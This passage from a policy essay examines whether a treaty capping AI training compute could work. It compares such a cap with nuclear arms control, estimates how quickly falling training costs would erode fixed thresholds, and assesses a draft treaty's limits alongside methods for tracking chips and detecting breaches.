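The nuclear cartel's control was temporary too. Uranium ore is fairly common, so the main obstacle was the equipment to enrich it. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. Pakistan used them to build a bomb, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Controls on nuclear equipment delayed most countries that wanted the bomb and stopped only some. Even if control over AI chips is also temporary, a limit on AI could still work if the chips stay scarce for as long as the limit has to last.

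Their remaining difference concerns strategic value. Even one old-fashioned bomb transforms a country's strategic position, whereas the value of an AI system rises gradually with its performance, so a treaty would have no natural threshold to enforce. But gradual value also makes small violations less tempting. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, a state that secretly trains a slightly better model gains only a small $G$, so less monitoring is needed to deter it. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first, though they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven. If it did, $G$ would be enormous. People who want to ban superintelligence have that case in mind, so the argument from gradual value doesn't apply to their proposal.

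### When inspections reveal too much

States have limited ships and aircraft even though both have many uses, so versatility alone can't make a technology uncontrollable. Vaynman and Volpe explain this with two dimensions, distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian. It depends on how the equipment looks, how people make it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. If military and civilian activity are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets a close inspection will reveal.

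States can usually cope with either of these difficulties alone. Shipyards are full of secrets, but a spy can recognise a battleship from outside. A uranium enrichment plant may serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors have to go in, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where states need intrusive inspections but would reveal too many secrets by allowing them.

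They sorted 24 military technologies into 29 historical cases, since some technologies changed over time. Agreements of some kind emerged in all 18 cases where military uses were easy to distinguish, though in three of these the winners of a war imposed the terms. Where military uses were hard to distinguish but the risk from inspections was manageable, agreements emerged in three of six cases. In the dead zone, where military uses were hard to distinguish and inspections were too risky, only one of five cases produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

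A technology can also move from one group to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, which is one reason the proposed missile freeze of 1964 failed. By 1972 missiles sat in underground silos and space rockets looked quite different, so each side could count the other's missiles without on-site inspections. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on antisatellite weapons failed.

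The table gives their ratings for nuclear, chemical and biological technology, along with their forecast for AI.

| Technology | Easy to distinguish? | Military integration | Civilian integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (1945–2020) | No | Low | Low | Treaty with inspections |
| Chemical (1850–2020) | No | Low | High | Treaty with inspections |
| Biological (1953–2020) | No | Low | High | Treaty without inspections |
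| AI (forecast) | No | High | High | Little prospect of agreement |

Chemical and biological technology have the same ratings but different outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons outside the dead zone because armies used them only for narrow purposes, but the same is true of biological weapons. Something beyond the two dimensions must explain the difference, perhaps that a laboratory can regrow a biological stockpile from a vial, or that the United States happened to reject the inspection draft in 2001.

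Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges", but AI isn't among their 29 cases. They left out technologies that only enhance other weapons, partly because states gain little from limiting those, so their data don't test the forecast. The forecast also concerns agreements on military AI, where inspectors would have to tell military systems from civilian ones. A cap on the size of training runs would apply to both, so inspectors would only need to establish how large a run was, much as the naval treaties limited ships by tonnage. High integration would still be a problem, because a data centre may hold a company's trade secrets and an army's logistics on the same machines.

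For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do rather than what they possess. Other states can often see the effects of an attack without inspecting anyone's software. They acknowledge the drawback that a response comes only after the damage. That may be tolerable for cyberattacks, but it wouldn't satisfy supporters of a ban on superintelligence.

### Training a model and running a copy

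Koonin's verification argument runs together activities that need very different amounts of equipment. His 70-billion-parameter model shows the difference. By a common rule of thumb, the compute for a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, an assumed but realistic figure, that comes to

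$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

At the speed assumed earlier, $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second for each chip, 1,000 chips would need six months to train this model, and eight chips in a bedroom would need about 62 years. If renting a chip costs two dollars an hour, someone renting the chips by credit card would pay nearly $9 million. The run of $10^{26}$ FLOP described at the start would take 16 times as much computation.

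A finished copy of the same model takes up only 140 gigabytes and can run on a few advanced chips. Koonin's remark that a bedroom can be a laboratory is therefore fair for running or altering existing models, but wrong for training new ones at the frontier. His point about rented clusters is stronger. Enforcing a treaty that limited runs as small as his example would require monitoring a great many ordinary customers, whereas a treaty that covered only the largest runs would affect a few companies.

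Supporters of limits base their nuclear analogy on this difference. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare chips with uranium. Both can lead to safe or harmful products, require heavy investment, and have a measurable quality, such as a chip's operations per watt or uranium's enrichment level. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training to enrichment and illustrates the scale with an Amazon data-centre campus planned for 960 megawatts, about the output of a large reactor. Even Klyman and Piliero, who think the differences outweigh the similarities, agree that states could restrict who builds advanced models, though they write that preventing a model's spread after its release would be "next to impossible".

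Chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, describes how the United States learned of the first Soviet bomb. Weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, and some senior officials still doubted the result until they saw other intelligence. According to the article, an equivalent for AI is unlikely. But the filters revealed a bomb only after it had exploded. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies mainly on inspectors who account for nuclear material beforehand, so the closer parallel for AI is an inventory of chips.

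A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. If a developer secretly trains a forbidden model and its weights leak, thousands of people could soon have it, whereas a country that secretly builds one bomb still has only one. A cap on training guards against this as long as nobody breaks it, because a model can't be copied until someone has trained it. But a single breach could do much more harm than a single breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the cap would have to be correspondingly harder to break.

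### Nuclear energy was dual-use too

Inspections of civilian nuclear technology are now routine, but the technology once looked hopeless to the people who had to control it. In 1955 a senior American official complained that many countries would soon be able to make large amounts of material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". American intelligence concluded in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons program looked much like a peaceful one. Vaynman and Volpe, who found both statements in the archives, rate peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish on all their criteria.

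Klyman and Piliero say the opposite, that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military work and AI does not. Each claim is right about some countries. A country that buys its fuel abroad and burns it in ordinary reactors is easy to tell from one building a bomb, but a country that enriches its own uranium is not. Negotiators drew much of the line themselves. The United States made agreements to supply fuel to partners that promised not to enrich uranium, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed enrichment only under inspection. Negotiators might be able to draw a line for AI too, for example by letting companies train large models only at registered sites.

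Nuclear inspections raised worries about commercial secrets too. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviets would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They came to accept inspections, partly because these would reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a closer precedent for AI, since private companies dominate both the chemical and AI industries. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but the convention still ended up with an intrusive inspection system.

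In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a 2024 briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Eoin McNamara notes that about 25 years passed between the first nuclear weapons and a working nonproliferation treaty. An AI treaty on that schedule would arrive around the middle of the century. McNamara also thinks it would be harder to agree on which dangers to ban for AI, because it affects most of society, while nuclear weapons are a matter of military security.

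### What an imperfect analogy can offer

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them use the analogy in ways that don't require the two technologies to be very alike. Critics of the analogy usually assume instead that its purpose is to supply a template.

One proposal for AI adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. States would deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Other researchers look to nuclear arms control for practical mechanisms. In a study of nuclear verification described by Hatz, Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as past nuclear verification if states concentrated on chips and developed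 the methods in advance. Hickey uses the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to argue for making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a rival will reject any scheme that seems to lock in another country's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until the last moment, trusting secrecy to protect their lead.

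Hatz shows that an analogy can be useful without being close, which is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the nuclear comparison just by listing differences. But Hatz's review can't show that the borrowed ideas would work. It also covers only works that engage with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so most of the people who wrote them presumably already thought the comparison worthwhile.

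### Where the analogy holds

The table separates training a frontier model from running a copied one, and "Depends" means the answer differs between the two. The three obstacles in the last rows all carry over to AI. Of the seven features that made nuclear control easier, only three carry over, and only for training. Those three matter disproportionately because nuclear inspectors' main job is to account for a scarce material. The nuclear precedent therefore gives some support to a cap on the largest training runs, but almost none to a treaty to control models already in circulation.

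| Feature of nuclear technology | Effect on control | Training a frontier model | Running a copied model | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a scarce input that inspectors can count | Helped | Yes, advanced chips | Barely | Depends |
| Needs very large sites | Helped | Yes | No | Depends |
| Only a few organisations can do it | Helped | Yes | No | Depends |
| Every extra weapon uses up more material | Helped | No, anyone with the weights can copy them | No | Fails |
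| Inspections reveal little about other activities | Helped | No, data centres hold many other secrets | No | Fails |
| There is a clear line between having it and not | Helped | No, unless a treaty sets one | No | Fails, except perhaps for superintelligence |
| Mass deaths had already shown the danger | Helped | No | No | Fails |
| Military and civilian work look alike | Hindered | Yes | Yes | Holds |
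| It has valuable civilian uses | Hindered | Yes, far more than nuclear technology | Yes, far more than nuclear technology | Holds |
| Rivals expect a military advantage from it | Hindered | Yes | Yes | Holds |

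## How long limits would hold as capability spreads

A cap on large training runs works only while dangerous models need large runs. Every year developers need less computation to reach the same performance, and when one company builds something new, others often have it within months. People often cite this spread of capabilities, called diffusion, as a reason to think that limits on AI are hopeless.

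### Four ways a capability spreads

Developers can copy a published method. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Sometimes a rival only has to learn that an idea works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but said little about how it was built. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson, who describe both cases, think competitors moved quickly because they had seen from o1 that the approach worked at scale.

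A developer can also release an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can strip out.

Developers can imitate a model without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original's capability with 3 percent of its training compute, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran distillation campaigns involving more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

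Finally, training gets cheaper. Better algorithms and data let a developer reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, even without access to anyone else's model. Chips also do more operations per dollar each year, which lets more people afford the operations a model needs but doesn't reduce how many it needs.

Some technologies hardly spread at all. Arbel and Tokson point to stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print advanced chips. The leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage depends on factories, capital and manufacturing skill, which nobody can acquire by reading a paper. AI methods therefore spread much faster than the ability to make AI chips, which is a good reason for a treaty to focus on the chips.

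### How far behind the followers are

From January to late May 2026, open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous, because an open model counted as level if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of simulated versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

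Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so the difference between four months and seven probably comes more from the dates and tests than from the models. For the Chinese comparison, Epoch required scores within one point of each other.

The real gaps may be longer. Companies sometimes don't release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the real gap is almost twice as long as public tests indicate.

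The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability separately. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI warned that these results didn't show whether open models would soon match the much larger jump that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

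The next leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did not match it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the 20-hour attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about half the time.

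A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Period | Average or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
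| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months (from 4 to 14) |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | Tests published July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
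| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### What cheaper training does to a legal threshold

Suppose that a capability takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today, and that the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year. After $t$ years it is

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{r^{\,t}}.$$

Researchers' estimates of $r$ include 3, 6 and 16. The table shows what each would mean after three years if chips stayed at the speed assumed earlier ($4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second). It includes two limits from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 advanced chips together outside monitored sites.

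| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips | Time until the need drops to $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 3.5 months | 18 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 13 days | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 17 hours | 6 weeks | 1.7 years |

Today a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take 1,000 chips almost eight years. A fixed ban on runs of that size or larger would soon stop working at any of these rates. Within three years, a company with 1,000 chips could legally train, in less than four months, the kind of model the ban was meant to prevent.

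Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-authored the draft treaty, separates two problems that arise as capability spreads in *The Closing Window* (2026). First, a company at a monitored site could train a dangerous model without exceeding the limit. Governments could respond by lowering the limit. Second, someone could eventually train such a model on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. Lowering the limit doesn't solve this unless inspectors also start looking for smaller clusters, which are far more numerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that the amount of monitored compute must either grow over time or be large from the start.

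Each tenfold reduction in a compute limit makes it hold about 2.1 years longer if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, 1.3 years longer at 6-fold and 10 months longer at 16-fold. But nobody knows how much compute the first superintelligence would take today, because nobody has built one. If it would take $10^{28}$ FLOP, a limit of $10^{24}$ would hold for between 3.3 and 8.4 years at these rates. If it would take only $10^{25}$, the same limit would hold for between 10 months and 2.1 years.

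### Why the estimates differ so much

Three of the lower estimates, listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (revised February 2026), put the fall at roughly 3- to 4-fold a year. The 6-fold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which checks its estimates by looking for models that matched an earlier level of capability with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median of 16-fold. Its author expected about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. The Epoch essay found estimates and error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 50.

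This disagreement is partly due to a shortage of data. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, so a few models can determine the result. For example, Epoch's list of models shows that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, apparently with 1/86 of the compute. If that pace were typical, the compute needed for a given score would fall about 3,000-fold a year. But Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored about the same as an Alibaba model from July 2025 with only an eighth less compute, which works out to a 1.6-fold fall a year. Epoch labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and Grok 4 may also have been unusually inefficient.

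Distillation adds another distortion, because the compute figure for a model that imitates another leaves out the computation that went into the original. Catching up therefore appears to take less compute than starting from nothing would. Estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. An earlier paper by the Epoch essay's author assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. A critic showed that this assumption could have made the paper's estimate of the growth rate up to nine times the true rate.

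*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* distinguishes two things that researchers measure. The first is how quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, which matters most to a government that wants to stop a known dangerous capability, such as designing a pathogen, from spreading. The second is how much more capable models become on a fixed compute budget, which matters most to a government that wants to keep all AI near its present level of capability.

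A yearly fall of 3- to 10-fold seems a sensible working range, but the evidence doesn't rule out much faster progress. Treaty negotiators would be wise to plan for the fast end, even though overestimating the rate will restrict some harmless research, because the limit may fail before anyone notices if they underestimate it.

### From "it spreads" to "it can't be regulated"

A limit on frontier models would also limit what can spread. Open and Chinese models have stayed within months of the leading models while the leading models kept improving. If the leading models stopped improving, the others would soon catch up, but their developers would then have no better model to copy. Distillation works best when the model being imitated is more capable, and a model's weights can be published only after someone has trained it.

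For the same reason, the lag doesn't show how quickly a follower could move ahead alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching today's frontier. Reaching superintelligence would take longer, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much.

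A limit on new training does nothing about models that are already public. It may not be enough even if the developer has kept a dangerous model private. Barnett points out that a company could delete such a model and be unable to prove to other governments that no copies remained. Because running a copy takes so few chips, inspectors who could find the training site might never find a copy in use. To work, a limit has to be in place before anyone trains the dangerous model.

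A technology can spread and still be regulated, because some rules don't rely on scarcity. Governments regulate cars and prescription drugs, though both are everywhere. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks quickly, yet they want governments to consider a measured pace for frontier development and international agreements on military AI. They see diffusion mainly as an argument against racing, because a country that speeds up its own development also speeds up its rivals'.

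### Would training keep getting cheaper under a cap?

The threshold calculation assumes that efficiency would improve as fast under a treaty as it does now. It might not, because some of the improvement seems to depend on ever larger training runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the switch from an older design called the LSTM to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs grow. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. The compute used for notable models was growing about 4-fold a year, so the gains may have come largely from using a few old ideas at larger scale rather than from a steady stream of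 inventions, and a cap on training compute would end gains of that kind.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. The experiments used at most $10^{18}$ FLOP, and the paper extends the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which the Epoch essay describes as a major source of progress and which may not need huge experiments. According to the essay, AI systems kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. AI could also take over some of the research. Barnett warns that models able to do this could make training much more efficient just by running, without any large training run.

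Progress under a cap would probably slow but not stop. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 2-fold a year instead of 6-fold, it would take 6.6 years rather than 2.6 to fall from $10^{26}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP. But models trained just below the cap would start improving immediately. Finke therefore doesn't expect a compute cap to pause AI development by itself, and Barnett thinks that delaying progress for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research too.

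### Which goals have a deadline

Once a model is published, nobody can recall it, so no treaty can permanently keep its capabilities from criminals. Governments have to make society more resilient to the models already in circulation.

The spread of AI capability matters much less to a ban on particular uses by governments. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, for example, binds the same few states however cheap the software becomes. Those states might break the promise, but not because more people can get the software.

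Other goals have a deadline, such as giving governments time to prepare before a new capability becomes widely available. If companies keep advancing, the 2026 measurements suggest governments have about four to seven months, or perhaps a year if public tests understate the gap. That is long enough to fix many software flaws but not to rebuild a country's defenses against pandemics.

If governments instead stop the largest training runs before a dangerous model exists, how long the cap lasts depends mainly on how fast training becomes more efficient. A cap set at a hundredth of the compute the model would need today would last between 1.7 and 4.2 years at the rates in the table. It could last longer if it slowed research or if governments kept tightening it. A cap could therefore give safety researchers a few years, but it could not hold for decades without other measures. Even if the compute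 needed only halved each year, it would fall about a thousandfold in ten years.

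## What an agreement would require, and whether breaches could be detected

A cap on large training runs could gain a few years, but only if governments found out when somebody exceeded it. The claim that nobody could verify such a cap is best tested against an actual design, such as the unusually complete draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles and would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

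### What the draft treaty asks of its members

The United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Other countries would have much less say, but joining would let them buy and use AI chips under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell those chips to outsiders. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments don't recognise it as a state. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

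The draft sets these limits on training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the maximum. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the maximum, though people could keep using them. The authors chose a limit below the level they consider dangerous, because nobody knows exactly where the danger starts and because efficiency gains will make any threshold less effective. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the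 change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could keep running existing AI services in their large data centres under supervision. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could limit how many the world makes each year.

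The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to track. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different kind of AI.

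If a member suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 of these inspections a year. But each one needs the council's consensus. The draft therefore lets the United States and China each block inspections of their own territory, so neither has a right to inspect the other's suspected secret sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Blocking an inspection would itself be suspicious, and negotiators could easily rewrite the consensus clause.

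A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The proposal cites Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran in June 2025. In both cases strong countries attacked a weaker one. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers, so a threat to attack there would be much less credible.

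### Which clusters inspectors could find

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared chips are doing what their owners say, and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips. How hard it is to find undeclared chips depends mostly on how many there are. The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgments and the time each cluster would need for a banned run of $10^{24}$ FLOP and for the run of $10^{26}$ FLOP used in earlier examples. Like the draft, it assumes that each chip performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, two and a half times the speed assumed earlier.

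| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips alone | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{26}$ FLOP | Could inspectors find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes, easily |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | 32 years | With difficulty |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years | With great difficulty |

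The largest sites need electrical substations and transmission lines and give off a great deal of heat, all of which satellites can already detect. Even public satellite images show the power lines that serve aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity. Nobody could secretly build a site as large as Amazon's planned 960-megawatt campus, which could power more than a million H100s if the chips used all the electricity, and somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling.

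Koonin writes that a national AI program has no "unique observable footprint". The word "unique" makes this defensible, since a data centre that trains a language model may look the same from above as one that serves advertisements. But satellites only need to locate the building if inspectors can then go inside. In Koonin's example of a developer who rents computers, the cloud company would know how many chips the developer was using and for how long. His claim holds for running or altering a copied model, but not for frontier training as long as that requires tens of thousands of chips.

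Clusters of around 1,000 chips are the hardest to classify. Inspectors might not find one, yet it could exceed the draft's training limit in 12 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding rogue data centres. The draft gives members 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but according to its own appendix, registering the smallest of these will probably take until the second year. A cluster that small would need about the same time to complete a banned run.

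### Following chips from the factory

Governments could start with sales records. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore count almost all new chips. No international body does this today. The nearest equivalent is American export controls, which try to keep advanced chips out of certain countries but don't include a register of where all the others are.

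Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite those controls. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips. It also cites a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

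If the smuggling estimate is right, even its low end would be enough chips for a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 12 days, provided someone gathered them in one place. A register of new chips would miss these, along with any that China makes in factories closed to inspectors. But smuggling into China under export controls doesn't show that chips would go missing as easily under a treaty. China's government has little reason to enforce American export rules, but a treaty would require it to find the chips and declare them. It could still find them and keep some back.

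Dodge and Hochberg think compute can't be inspected or capped, but they also want the United States to tighten its controls on chips, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". Compute caps and export controls both depend on knowing where chips go. Export controls can work with more gaps because they only need to slow a rival down, whereas under a treaty each side must be confident that the other isn't hiding enough chips to matter.

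### Checking what the chips are computing

Inspectors inside a declared site can count chips, install cameras and seal equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. But a camera can't show whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out.

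Security features inside a chip could record its work or stop it from running unapproved software. Some versions are already common because they protect customers from hackers. A treaty would need versions that could withstand attacks by a chip owner with a government's backing. In 2024 Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that these would take two to five years to develop, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since.

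Inspectors could also attach devices to existing chips. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips and check it against the work the owner declared. Sensors could measure the chips' electricity use to estimate how much computation they did. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trusted, to see whether it gave the same results and accounted for all the computation. Nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested a complete system based on either built-in features or added devices, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around both until researchers make substantial progress.

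Cruder methods are closer to ready. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require cables that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. If they still couldn't tell what a site was doing, the draft would require its owner to switch the chips off. Inspectors can verify a shutdown with today's technology, but a shutdown would deprive people of AI services they already use. Governments that signed before the better tools were ready would have to accept either weaker assurance or the loss of those services.

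None of these tools would show whether a model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. This objection is strong against a treaty that bans models with certain dangerous abilities, but weaker against a cap on computation, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. However, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that governments could verify that every run stayed below the cap and still discover that the cap was too high.

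### Spies, defectors and whistleblowers

The other three methods depend on people. Intelligence agencies could look for secret projects, inspectors could interview staff, and employees could report violations. Agencies already spy on foreign technology programs, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower schemes simple enough to set up now. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families to make reporting more likely.

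The Soviet germ-weapons program suggests that insiders may take too long to report a breach. Although the program was large, the defection that exposed it came 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. Nobody had promised Soviet scientists asylum for reporting a breach, and some AI researchers might speak up sooner because they fear the technology themselves. Even so, a treaty meant to last five or ten years can't rely on a defector to expose a breach in time.

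Several imperfect methods could work well together. Suppose each of the six has a 30 percent chance of catching a violation. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88.$$

But a hidden stock of older chips would have no taps, sensors or new security features. That would leave only the three methods that depend on people, and the chance of detection would fall to $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66 percent. It would fall further if one security service kept all the staff silent, because the three methods would then fail together.

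### How well nuclear verification worked

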